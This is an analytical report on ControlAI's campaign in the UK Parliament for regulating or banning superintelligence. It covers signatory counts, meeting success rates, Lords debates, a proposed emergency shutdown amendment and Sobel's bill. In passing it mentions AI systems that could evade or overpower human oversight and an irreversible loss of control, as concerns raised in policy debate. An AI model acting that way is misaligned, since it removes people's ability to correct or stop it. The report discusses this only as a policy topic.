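By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's campaign statement. According to lgonza and a co-author, 93 of them sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. That means about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the 650 in the Commons. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after this count, so some of the 32 may have left office since.

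California Insider reported that the list passed 100 names in the second week of December 2025, up from about 25 a year earlier. The published figure has barely moved since May 2026. Fortune put it at more than 125 at the end of July, and Sobel used the same number in an article about his plans for a bill. ControlAI may have stopped updating its total, or its staff may have spent the summer working on the bill instead of collecting new signatures.

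### How many of the lawmakers it briefed signed

ControlAI's staff had held at least 160 meetings by early May. lgonza and the co-author calculate that 48.5% of them produced a supporter, which fits the "~1 in 2" that Andrea Miotti reports. Their figure excludes supporters who signed by email or before their meeting started. Including those people gives 78%, which is far too high a success rate for the meetings.

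If all 160 meetings were with different lawmakers, a 48.5% rate would yield about 78 supporters. The other 47, more than a third of the list, would have signed before any briefing from ControlAI. The number who did so is probably higher, since some meetings were with staffers or the Prime Minister's office.

In May 2025, only one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had briefed were supporters. Her pitch may have improved after that, but the rate could have risen even with the same pitch, because some lawmakers take months to decide.

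### A comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns, which they chose for variety. They looked at how many people each campaign signed up, how long it took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. They conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate in the group, and with fewer resources.

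The campaign they consider most similar is Zero Hour, which asks parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill. It gained the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, or 94 a year, but its lead comes entirely from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Zero Hour's supporters include 192 MPs, and both campaigns have recruited MPs at about 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the EU, signed up 87 MPs in roughly 12 months.

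ControlAI had a harder start than the People's Pledge or Zero Hour. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and a poll had already found 61% support for a referendum. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and an issue that most members had never heard of, so it is impressive that it matched Zero Hour's pace among MPs.

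The ratings of how much each campaign asked for are less convincing. lgonza and the co-author call an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition, a low commitment because an MP only adds a name to a list. They rate ControlAI's request as high, but its supporters also add their names to a list, and the governing party had already promised the regulation it requests. One reason to rate ControlAI's request higher is that an MP risks more ridicule by signing a text about extinction than by signing a motion about the climate.

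They also say that ControlAI has signed up 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the size of the Commons and the Lords together. They seem to have counted supporters in the devolved legislatures but left the 279 seats there out of the total. Including those seats lowers the share to about 7%.

lgonza and the co-author recommend more funding for ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction. Their comparison covers staff numbers but not budgets, and it measures recruitment, not changes in the law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign with well over 100 staff, got a climate bill into the Queen's Speech 18 months after its launch and an act of Parliament two years later. ControlAI has been briefing parliamentarians for about two years and has no law to show for it yet.

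### Two debates in the House of Lords

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first Lords debate on 8 January 2026. He thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing his speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). He wanted the government to say publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in the UK and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. All three requests go further than the campaign statement.

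Some other speakers had different worries. Baroness Kidron spoke mainly about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle began by saying she was somewhat sceptical, then discussed power cuts in Berlin and undersea cables.

Three weeks later, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath led a debate on an international moratorium. He also thanked ControlAI, as did Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. None of the three named any ControlAI staff, so the transcripts don't show who helped them.

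Hunt borrowed an argument from Baroness Harding about the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. He thought the UK could likewise lead on rules for superintelligence before anyone could build it.

Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister replied, five wanted a moratorium or an international ban, judging by the transcript on Westminster Brief. The other five either opposed one or thought it wouldn't work, at least for now. Lord Tarassenko called a moratorium unenforceable and backed Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. He also suggested giving the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, a legal right to inspect them, because it currently relies on companies' consent.

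One opponent feared that if the West alone stopped developing superintelligence, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it first. He argued that it would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. Winga thinks it would be harder to hide, because he expects it to require huge data centres for a long time. Much of the case for an enforceable ban depends on which of them is right.

### The amendment on emergency shutdowns

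Alex Sobel tabled amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 18 March 2026. ControlAI helped him draft it, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment would have allowed the government to take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Ministers could have used these powers if an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and this was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption, significant damage to national security or severe harm to human life. Data centres would have needed the equipment for a shutdown, a secure line to the government and regular drills.

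Under the wording in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the amendment's powers would have applied only in an emergency involving a system already available to many people in the UK or to essential services. The amendment would not have stopped anyone from developing superintelligence, and its powers would apparently not have applied if a company lost control of a model before releasing it.

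The amendment mentions superintelligence only as an example of AI that can escape human oversight, in a list of dangers that the government would have had to cover in six-monthly reports. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* overstates this by presenting the text as defining superintelligence, possibly for the first time in law.

MPs debated the amendment on 16 June. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Sobel that he recognised his concerns but that the bill already gave the government enough power. He said that if a compromised network threatened national security, a minister could order the organisation running it to stop using an AI model and isolate it (Hansard, 2026). Such an order would help only if the organisation could comply in time, which is why Sobel wanted the equipment and the drills.

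NC12 never came to a vote. A summary in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that MPs voted on three other amendments and rejected them all. They then passed the bill and sent it to the Lords, where a peer could propose a similar power. No peer is known to have done so.

lgonza and the co-author also mention a further debate on advanced AI, which a Commons committee had approved for Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber. No known record shows whether it took place.

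### Sobel's bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP argue for a new law in a short speech. ControlAI had written the draft with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

The bill would make it illegal to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in the UK. Pinsent Masons report that offenders could face large fines or prison, and that the government would have a duty to seek a global ban. The bill defines superintelligence by its ability to overpower or evade the people in charge and so seriously damage national security. Nobody could safely test for this ability by letting a system use it. This may be why the bill also provides for monitoring and restricting the precursors of superintelligence, so that the authorities could step in earlier.

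Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

The government had already rejected the bill, telling reporters that a ban wasn't the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill's second reading, when MPs can debate its principles, was due on 13 November. No known report describes a debate that day, and as of early December 2026 there is no sign that the bill has moved forward. Without government support, it almost certainly won't become law.

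### The government's reply

In November 2025, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra wrote in an answer that the possibility of superintelligence being developed "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In February 2026, another minister, Lord Leong, told peers that some experts expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

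They answer calls for new laws by saying that the UK already regulates AI. At the end of Hunt's debate, Lloyd said that existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use, each in its own field. Ofcom covers online safety, for example, and the Financial Conduct Authority covers banks. She added that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and that companies were using its findings to improve their safeguards. She said she could not speculate about further legislation.

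This approach makes sense for a medical chatbot or a system that approves loans. It does much less to address the danger ControlAI describes, which could arise while a company is still developing a system, before anyone uses it. One peer in the debate objected that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. Labour would also have had no reason to promise new rules in 2024 if existing ones were enough.

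By July 2026, ministers were emphasising a "regulation for growth" bill, which they hoped would help the UK benefit from AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

ControlAI has concentrated on backbenchers and peers, who don't make these decisions. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025. They found about one with ControlAI, and none at the technology department. Ministers were hearing far more from companies than from people who wanted to stop them. This doesn't prove that the companies blocked regulation, since they have many ordinary reasons to meet ministers.

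### Canada, the United States and Germany

ControlAI has repeated the briefings abroad with very few staff. It had briefed 279 lawmakers worldwide by March 2026, according to Miotti. By May, its one employee in Canada had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary committees there had held several hearings on the risks of superintelligence. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as aides in more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI also had one employee in Germany, where results are harder to find. Its Canadian statement goes much further than the British one by calling for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI lists several MPs and senators as supporters, including Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs. At least some politicians will therefore sign a call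 for a ban without first being offered a milder text.

### What the signatures prove

The best evidence of ControlAI's influence is that it drafted Sobel's bill, contributed to his amendment and helped with speeches in both Lords debates. Parliament would probably not have had this particular bill without ControlAI.

It is harder to show that the briefings changed anyone's mind. Fairfax was already worried when ControlAI gave him support and perhaps a reason to act now. He told peers that he had been interested in the subject all his life, had first spoken about it in the Lords in his twenties and had raised it again two years earlier.

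PauseAI UK, another campaign group, organised its own letter and helped with a Westminster Hall debate on 10 December 2025. The MP who opened the debate thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping him prepare, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). ControlAI announced its hundredth supporter the next day. A parliamentarian who signed that week might have been responding to either group or both.

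The news gave politicians further reasons to worry. Fairfax built his debate around a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that could evade human control. Hunt quoted an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published that week and a report in which the government's own AI Security Institute said the worst case was an irreversible loss of control. ControlAI could help peers use this material but hadn't created it, and some peers might have called for a debate without its help.

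Critics on the forum LessWrong have also objected that few of the supporters are MPs and that the statement they signed is mild. The first objection is correct, as MPs made up only 37% of the list in May 2026. Peers can still be useful, and they secured both Lords debates. But a government with a majority in the Commons can ignore 46 MPs, especially if some of them belong to parties that oppose it anyway.

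ControlAI answers the second objection by saying that the statement is only a first step and that supporters will go on to do harder things. The letter to Burnham is the best evidence for this so far, because its signatories asked for a ban. John McDonnell, for example, had already supported the campaign statement when he signed the letter. If all 70 or so signatories were existing supporters, about three-quarters of the campaign's supporters at Westminster had moved from backing regulation to backing a ban. But the overlap may be smaller, and no published count shows how many signatories were MPs, who would have to pass the bill.
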